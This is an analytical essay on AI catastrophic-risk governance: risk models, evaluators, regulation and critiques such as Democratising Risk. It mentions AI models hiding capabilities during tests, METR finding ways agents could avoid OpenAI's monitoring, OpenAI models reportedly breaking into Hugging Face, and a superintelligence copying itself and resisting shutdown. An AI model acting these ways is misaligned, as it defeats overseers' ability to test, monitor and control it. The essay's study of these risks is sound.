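In this example, AI adds €26 million a year in harm. None of the three figures more than doubles, but together the increases multiply the harm by 3.6. The same calculation can be used to compare safeguards. Cutting the success rate from 4% to 3% would save €9 million a year, while reducing attempts from 1,500 to 1,350 would save €3.6 million.

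The estimate is much less useful for deciding whether a model has crossed a limit. Suppose the company's limit is €50 million a year, and experts think the success rate with AI could be from 2.5% to 8%. Yearly harm would then be between €22.5 million and €72 million, so it could be below or above the limit. Murray and colleagues deal with this uncertainty by running the calculation many times with different plausible values and reporting the range of results.

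Their colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks and found that AI increased the risk from every type they studied. In some scenarios the model let attackers do new things, and in others it mostly let them work faster or let less skilled people take part. A single capability test would probably miss some of these differences.

Jackson and colleagues warn that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. If an attack has two stages and AI gives a 50% chance of success at each, the overall chance is 25% if the two are independent. But an AI model that is good at one stage is likely to be good at the other, and if every attacker who succeeds at one stage also succeeds at the other, the overall chance is 50%. Checking for such links quickly becomes laborious as inputs are added, since five inputs form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

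### Has a model crossed the line?

Earlier in 2026, Jackson and colleagues also proposed a third method, which uses Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which each item has a probability that depends on the items leading to it. New evidence about one item changes the probabilities of the others. The network can include defences as well as dangers, so it can estimate the chance that a model causes society more than a given level of harm.

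A minimal version has just two items, the model's true capability and its test result. Suppose that experts give a new model a 10% chance of having a dangerous capability. The test detects the capability 80% of the time when it is present, but also gives a false alarm 20% of the time when it is absent. If the model tests positive, then by Bayes' rule:

P(dangerous | positive) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 0.31

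A company that had promised to stop at 25% would have to stop. If the model tested negative, the probability would fall to about 3%. But workshop participants worried that models can tell when somebody is testing them. If a dangerous model hid its ability often enough to cut the detection rate to 40%, a negative result would leave a probability of about 8%. (These numbers are invented too.)

The method suits regulation because a company can state in advance what probability will trigger a pause or an audit. But an item with ten yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations, and few of those combinations would have any data. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot easily show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

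### Checking a model of something that has never happened

Risk models of an AI catastrophe, like survey forecasts, cannot be checked against past cases. The workshop did not settle what standard of proof to use instead.

Participants suggested partial checks. Researchers can give novices a task, let half of them use an AI model, and compare the difference in results with what the risk model assumed. They can also vary each input to the risk model to see which ones change its output. They can keep a list of assumptions and update the risk model when one fails, for example after a new kind of attack. These checks can reveal a bad risk model, but a risk model could pass all of them and still omit the most important scenario.

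This gap is serious for regulation. Analysts can study only a few scenarios, so their totals may be closer to a minimum than a best estimate. That is good enough for comparing safeguards, but a regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know how bad things could be, and these methods are weakest at estimating that.

Workshop participants favoured using several risk models with different assumptions. Even if two models gave different estimates of the total damage, the same safeguard might come out as most helpful in both, and decision-makers could then adopt it with more confidence. Participants were divided over using AI systems in place of scarce human experts, because AI would be cheaper but would be helping to judge the danger of systems much like itself.

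Developers of all three methods helped write the workshop paper, and some organised the event, so their view that AI needs more risk modelling is not neutral. Their account of the methods' weaknesses is more convincing because it counts against their own work.

### Outside assessors

Some participants thought that developers should build a basic risk model and outside evaluators should challenge it with their own information. An organisation that sells services to a developer should not also audit it. Participants also discussed a scientific body, similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to compare rival risk models, and a confidential reporting service like the one NASA runs for aviation. They did not resolve how to protect the scientific body from companies and governments that want reassuring answers.

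In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access much like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

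There is already some evidence that such access is useful. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* describes how two researchers spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and reward. A published safety framework would probably not have revealed this gap. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

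Anthropic compared its assessors to the examiners who work inside banks, although bank examiners have legal authority and these assessors have access because the companies agreed to it. The EU Code requires outside evaluation unless the model is no more dangerous than an earlier safe one or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. SB 53 requires a company only to describe how it uses outside assessors.

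### Should developers set their own limits?

Developers have a reasonable case for setting their own thresholds. They know their models better than officials do, and the best tests change too quickly for legislation. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of imposing detailed technical mandates like those in an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed.

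Fixed thresholds become outdated. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code assumed that its systemic risk rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which covered a handful of models when the Act passed, might soon cover hundreds. California requires a yearly review of its definitions for this reason.

However, these arguments support letting developers design the tests much more strongly than they support letting developers decide how much risk other people should bear. The same distinction applied to the physicists who reviewed the colliders. A company also loses money when it delays a model, and may loosen its limits if a competitor does. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promises to say so publicly and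 to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

It would be better for a public authority to set the level of harm society will accept, and for developers to propose ways to measure whether a model stays below it. SB 53 does part of this by defining catastrophe in law, but it does not specify how likely a catastrophe must be before a company has to stop.

### The rules and the four dimensions

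These rules emphasize anticipation more than the other three dimensions of responsible innovation. The EU Code requires companies to estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached. This is close to what catastrophic risk researchers have long wanted, and it goes well beyond the median cases that Brundage found in technology assessment in 2014.

Reflexivity gets less attention. The Code encourages staff to challenge decisions, and both the Code and SB 53 discourage retaliation against people who raise concerns. But these measures concern whether a model is safe enough. No rule requires a company to explain why it is building a more powerful model or who would benefit from it.

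The public has very little role in these rules and commitments. The Seoul companies agreed to explain "how, if at all" they involve outsiders, including the public, so a company could keep the promise by saying that it doesn't involve them. The EU Code mentions interviews with lay people and community consultations only as the last of eight examples of ways to gather information. Members of the public can report incidents in California and, since August 2026, send complaints to the AI Office. Both channels let people object after something has gone wrong, whereas the stage gate for the SPICE balloon required its team to understand public views before the test.

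Responsiveness varies most. European officials can restrict or withdraw a model. Under SB 53, California can fine a company for breaking rules the company set for itself, but it cannot stop a release. The federal government stopped a release in June 2026, but it had to use export controls.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed clearer federal powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compares three proposals as of 4 December 2026, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 could stay in force.

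The federal proposals differ in how much they would require before a release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. Critics saw the June interventions as a form of licensing, and this bill would make licensing an explicit legal requirement. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and give them the legal authority that METR's staff lack. The draft would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

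Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's estimate of the pace of progress held, the length of tasks AI models can complete would grow 32-fold before evaluators began work.

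## The dispute over who defines catastrophe

California's law and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel set very different thresholds for a catastrophe, and each threshold reflects a judgement about which losses matter most. The field's most influential such judgement was to define existential risk by humanity's lost potential. Critics object that a small and unusual group of people made it. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp set out this objection in *Democratising Risk*, first published in December 2021. Both worked in the field, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

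### Whose idea of a good future?

Cremer and Kemp call the field's original outlook the "techno-utopian approach", which combines total utilitarianism, transhumanism and a strong form of longtermism. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom listed the failure to reach technological maturity as a kind of existential catastrophe. Maturity means roughly the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that people could feasibly achieve. On this view, if people live sustainably and as equals for the next billion years but make no major technological progress, they have suffered an existential catastrophe, as they would have if a nuclear war had killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp think many people would find it strange to put these two futures in the same class.

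Cremer and Kemp argue that few people share the ethics behind the definition. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, so total utilitarians must be even rarer. A 2007 survey of a transhumanist association drew 760 responses, 90% of them from men. But neither survey measured what the public wants from the distant future, and Cremer and Kemp accept that researchers still need to find out. Their claim that most people would reject the techno-utopian approach is plausible but largely untested.

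This matters more because the field's researchers advise governments and much of its money comes from billionaires. Cremer and Kemp conclude that a small, well-connected minority has gained too much influence over decisions that affect everyone.

Ord's definition looks more neutral, because it refers to humanity's long-term potential without saying what that potential is. Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can list the threats to humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is. A transhumanist may see a halt to technological progress as a threat, while someone who fears new weapons may see it as protection. This is a good objection to the wider definition, but it hardly applies to extinction, which would rule out what almost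 everyone considers a good future. Cremer and Kemp largely accept this.

### The interests of people alive today

The choice of definition makes an enormous difference to the mathematics. *Democratising Risk* cites a calculation by Bostrom that starts from a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people could live in the future. Suppose someone cuts the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The expected number of lives saved is:

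- **Counting possible future people:** 0.01 × 10⁵⁴ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³²
- **Counting only the eight billion people alive today:** 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻²⁰ = 8 × 10⁻¹¹, or less than a billionth of one life

Cremer and Kemp object that the first kind of calculation lets a guess about a tiny probability outweigh any ordinary good. They compare it to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger who claims to be a wizard offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the promised reward is so large that handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it.

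Defenders of the field can reply that the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on such numbers. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected eight million people now alive. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley made this kind of case in detail in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), arguing that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on prevention. They also thought that democratic governments could not base policy on strong longtermism, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation.

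Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future births. The two sides therefore agree that preventing extinction is important, but they disagree about how much people should give up for it and whether a future without further technological progress would be a catastrophe.

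### Citizens' assemblies and other remedies

*Democratising Risk* recommends separating the study of risk from ethics. Scientists can estimate how many people an engineered virus would kill without agreeing on what an ideal society looks like. Cremer and Kemp also want researchers to state their moral and factual assumptions, learn from disaster research and climate science, and recruit people with different values and backgrounds. Under their proposal, assemblies of ordinary citizens would discuss the field's policy recommendations and decide whether to approve them.

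To show that such assemblies would decide well, they cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers outperforms a less diverse group whose members are individually better. But everyone in Hong and Page's model agrees on which solutions are better and differs only in how they search for them, which isn't true of people who want different futures. A better argument for assemblies is that people who will bear a risk should have a say in whether to accept it, even if experts would estimate it more accurately.

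When Cremer posted about *Democratising Risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter named Rubi complained that the paper never mentioned how hard it is to include future generations in democratic decisions. An assembly could appoint members to speak for people who have not been born, but somebody would still have to decide what those people want.

### The reception

In a post about *Democratising Risk*, Cremer described writing the paper as emotionally draining. The published draft was version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed it, and Cremer and Kemp had chosen about half of them for their likely scepticism. Many reviewers disagreed respectfully and improved the arguments. Others, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared the paper would offend important funders. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified. They said they had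 lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper.

Several funders answered in the comments. William MacAskill, a leading figure in effective altruism, expressed regret and offered to fund critical work. Another commenter wrote that whoever had warned the authors "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", the foundation that later helped start the debate over mirror life. These assurances are encouraging, but they came after the reviewers had pressured the authors. Cremer gives only one side's account and names none of the people who objected. Still, scholars in a field with few funders may censor themselves even if no funder would have punished them.

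Other commenters criticised the paper itself. Rubi called it poorly argued and said it ignored the case for differential technological development, speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp had asked why this should be easier than banning the dangerous ones. One possible answer is that a single funder can pay for a vaccine without anyone else's consent, whereas a ban works only if nearly everyone obeys it. Cremer and Kemp replied that they were listing open questions, and that little peer-reviewed research supported basing policy on differential development.

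They do give an example of successful restraint, the 1976 convention against hostile weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research in that area. But weather modification was probably easier for armies to give up than AI would be, because AI has many more military and commercial uses.

### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

*Democratising Risk* also criticises the methods used in the field. In many of the field's best-known texts, researchers list hazards, such as AI and asteroids, and ask whether each one could kill everybody, as in Ord's table. Researchers who study disasters and climate change often divide a risk into four parts instead. In a flood, the hazard is the rising river. Exposure is how many people live where the water will reach, and vulnerability is how badly it will harm them, which depends partly on whether their houses have an upper floor. The fourth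 part is the response, which can add dangers, for instance if an evacuation traps people on a flooded road.

The table applies this to an AI-assisted attack on hospital computers.

| Part of the risk | In this example | One way to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An AI model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software | Restrict access to the model |
| Exposure | Most hospitals run the same software | Buy from several suppliers |
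| Vulnerability | Staff cannot treat patients without it | Practise working on paper |
| Response | Officials shut down every hospital network as a precaution | Plan smaller shutdowns in advance |

Suppose 600 hospitals run the same software and 200 of them cannot treat emergencies without it. If attackers used an AI model to disable the software everywhere, 200 emergency departments would close. If 150 of those 200 hospitals had learned to work on paper, the same attack would close only 50, although the model would be just as dangerous.

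AI companies' safety thresholds measure what a model can do, so they mostly cover the hazard and give little indication of whether hospitals could cope. Reducing vulnerability has limits, too. Paper records would not protect against a system that could defeat every human precaution, so anyone who expects such a system will still want to stop developers from building it. Analysing more than the hazard also takes more work, as Cremer and Kemp acknowledge.

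### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

AI could also make a society more vulnerable over time. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system escaping control and killing everyone. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions build up, "gradually weakening systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

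One of Kasirzadeh's examples of decisive risk is a thought experiment attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to build computers. The goal is harmless, but a very powerful system might cause harm in pursuing it.

An accumulative catastrophe might begin with fake media that makes people distrust news and elections. Meanwhile, automation puts many people out of work, and banks, hospitals and power companies come to depend on the same few AI systems. Then a cyberattack that the country could once have survived cuts off electricity and payments together, and people no longer trust the government enough to follow its instructions.

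This could happen only if the damage builds up faster than people repair it. If AI removes 3% of institutions' original strength each year and reforms restore 2%, institutions will lose half their strength in 50 years, but they will lose none if reforms restore the full 3%. Some experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules, which would make full repair more likely. The hypothesis also needs a reason why the collapse would be permanent, since countries have recovered from wars and failed governments.

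Kasirzadeh presents the decisive view as the conventional one and quotes Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. But Bostrom's 2002 classification already included the "whimper", in which the things people value disappear gradually.

The distinction matters for law. California's definition counts only harm from a single incident, so it would not cover most of an accumulative catastrophe until the final step. The EU's definition of systemic risk fits better because it can include harms that build up slowly. The distinction may also change how researchers model AI catastrophes. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne must become more complicated to cover more of the possible causes.

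### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI needs a special theory of catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare it with electricity and the internet, which had enormous effects, but over decades. A better AI method changes little until companies turn it into products and other organisations reorganise their work around them. Safety rules slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous.

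Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world. They expect people to limit the power of AI systems by ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and restricted access. They think people who fear a misaligned AI often assume that someone would give a system great responsibility before it had proved reliable in less important work. They would rather make society resilient than confine advanced AI to a few approved companies, which would concentrate power and create single points of failure. In the terms of the hospital example, they mainly want to reduce vulnerability and exposure.

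Events in 2026 support the claim about slow adoption. AI models improved rapidly on METR's tests but have not yet had a large effect on economic output or employment. The claim about control has weaker support. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and METR found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its agents. At least one leading company therefore gave its systems considerable freedom before it could supervise them properly.

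Neither problem caused a catastrophe, and OpenAI then extended its monitoring. People usually make a technology safer this way, by learning from failures. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strong if failures stay small enough to learn from, but much weaker if the first serious failure could be irreversible.

### Would there be time to intervene?

A simpler argument is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off, but by 2023 he was warning that misuse of AI could be catastrophic.

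In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) think that intervening after someone has built a superintelligence would probably be useless. Such a system might copy itself to other computers, hack into weapons facilities, and anticipate any attempt to shut it down. This conclusion follows partly from their definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds people's abilities in virtually every area, including planning and persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask how the system got the money, network access and machines it needed to carry out its plans.

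Swoboda and colleagues are more hopeful about stopping before anyone builds a superintelligence, but developers might not recognise the danger, and competition would push them to continue. They point out that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023, when the economic benefits of generative AI were still limited. (Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the institute.) A pause would now cost far more, since by Todd's count OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion in combined annualised revenue by July 2026. But a government may be able to act without the companies' agreement, as the US Commerce Department did against Anthropic in June 2026.

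Swoboda and colleagues also examine the argument that human failings, such as recklessness, bias and poor judgement, lie behind any AI catastrophe, so correcting those failings would be enough to prevent one. They reply that if every bad decision counts as a human failing, the argument is true but useless, because it leaves open which failings to correct. Identifying them may require studying the extreme scenarios that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. They accept, though, that better human decisions would reduce many serious risks from AI.

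### Hidden assumptions in the literature

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined what papers on AI and existential risk assume. They searched two databases of academic journals, Scopus and Web of Science, on 27 September 2024 and found 233 items. Removing duplicates left 188, screening the abstracts left 110, and a closer reading left 81. At least two of the three authors read each paper.

They found that many papers treat AI as a rival to humans and take success in games or tests as evidence of general ability. A considerable share link the loss of control to consciousness or similar mental states, often without showing how a machine could acquire them. Many also calculate probabilities for events that have never happened. One paper, for example, speculates that AI agents built on language models could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%. Almost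 none discuss the chips, investment, infrastructure and politics on which AI depends.

The last finding is the most useful, because a forecast of runaway progress should explain where the computing power will come from. But the review is weak evidence about the danger itself, since a badly argued paper can still be right. Bareis and colleagues mostly report their findings with words like "many" and "almost none" instead of counts. They acknowledge that they missed work outside the two databases, and much writing on AI risk appears in books, blogs and papers not published in journals. They also group together people with opposing aims. They say the investor Marc Andreessen helped bring existential risk into the centre of American policymaking, although they describe him as an accelerationist, someone who wants faster technological progress.

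Some of the evidence they cite looks weaker after 2026. The philosopher David Thorstad had argued that slowing hardware progress and falling research productivity made runaway growth in AI capabilities unlikely. METR has since found that AI is probably speeding up progress at Anthropic. AI has begun to offset the decline in research productivity, though the speedup is still far from the explosive growth Thorstad doubted, and physical limits may yet slow progress.

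In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates how AI affects people's rights, published a related criticism, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that debates about superintelligence treat its arrival as inevitable, when societies could still choose whether to build it. They also object to treating experts' guesses about AI like measured frequencies, such as the results of repeated coin tosses. Finally, they think the focus on extinction is not neutral, even though nearly everyone opposes extinction, because the calculations leave out values that are hard to quantify, such as dignity and justice.

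Loi and colleagues add that researchers may neglect dangers with long causal chains. For example, human rights abuses could weaken democracy, weaker democracies could find it harder to cooperate, and countries that cannot cooperate could fail to deal with an existential threat. This sequence resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe. They propose an alternative that includes assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights, and investigating discrimination, data centres and the conditions of workers who help train AI.

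Loi and colleagues are right to warn about false precision, but leaving numbers out doesn't remove the uncertainty. A government that ignores a danger because nobody can measure it has in effect assumed that the risk is low. They also claim that a focus on distant risks suits AI companies because it doesn't threaten current profits. This is harder to believe now that the EU can impose large fines on companies that fail to manage systemic risks.

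### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many critics say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy. Bareis and colleagues treat this as unavoidable, since politicians and the public have limited attention. Swoboda and colleagues disagree. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in AI investment than talk of existential risk, and note that California and the Biden administration acted on current harms during the debate over extinction. They also cite an analysis by Erich Grunewald, which found that interest in AI ethics and funding for organisations working on it had held steady or grown. This evidence doesn't rule out that interest in AI ethics would have grown faster without the warnings.

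*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophic ones.

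This is good evidence that people can worry about both. But the experiments had people read a few headlines, which is different from following years of news coverage, and they measured opinions, not how institutions divide their time and money. A legislature with limited time may have to choose between two problems that voters care about equally. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, but we can't tell from this figure whether the money would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination or privacy.

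Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should cover any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, from biased algorithms to autonomous weapons. They want people who study social harms and people who study catastrophes to work together more and to take part in political discussions of AI safety. Their definition would end some arguments over who counts as a safety researcher. However, a funder would still have to weigh the near certainty of some discrimination against a small chance of extinction, and that comparison depends on the same disputed values that Cremer and Kemp wrote about.

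### Emergency powers

Fear of a catastrophe can also lead governments to do harm. The international relations scholars Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry raised this worry in *Existential Security* (2023). They draw on the idea of securitisation, which means treating something as a security issue so that exceptional measures seem justified. If leaders claim to be protecting humanity's survival, their opponents can look irresponsible, and ordinary disagreement about costs, rights and alternatives may seem dispensable.

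*Democratising Risk* notes that the United States adopted the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It also notes that the threat of sudden nuclear war became the reason for letting the president alone order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters when governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the disaster's severity and size. The powers may not have caused the deaths, since governments that were already struggling may have used more of them.

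Cremer and Kemp are particularly worried by a 2019 paper in which Bostrom considered technologies that might let small groups devastate civilisation. One of his proposed safeguards was constant worldwide surveillance, perhaps with everyone wearing a device fitted with cameras and microphones. The proposal depends on such destructive technology being possible, but a government looking for an excuse could easily treat that possibility as fact, as Nordmann warned. Cremer and Kemp add that surveillance might not help, because the states and companies that control it often develop the dangerous technology themselves.

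The American government's handling of AI in 2026 has some of these features, since it gave the review of new models to the security establishment and did not publish its framework. But its reported motives for acting against Anthropic did not include concern about human extinction, so this was not a clear case of what Hobson and Corry feared. Governments can also deal with catastrophic risk through ordinary politics. California and the European Union passed laws on it after public debate, with published definitions and limits on what officials may do.

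But ordinary politics is slow, and a government without suitable laws will probably respond to a dangerous model with whatever powers it has. Legislators can make abuse of those powers less likely by settling the rules beforehand. They should also make any emergency order expire on a set date unless they vote to renew it, because temporary powers often become permanent.
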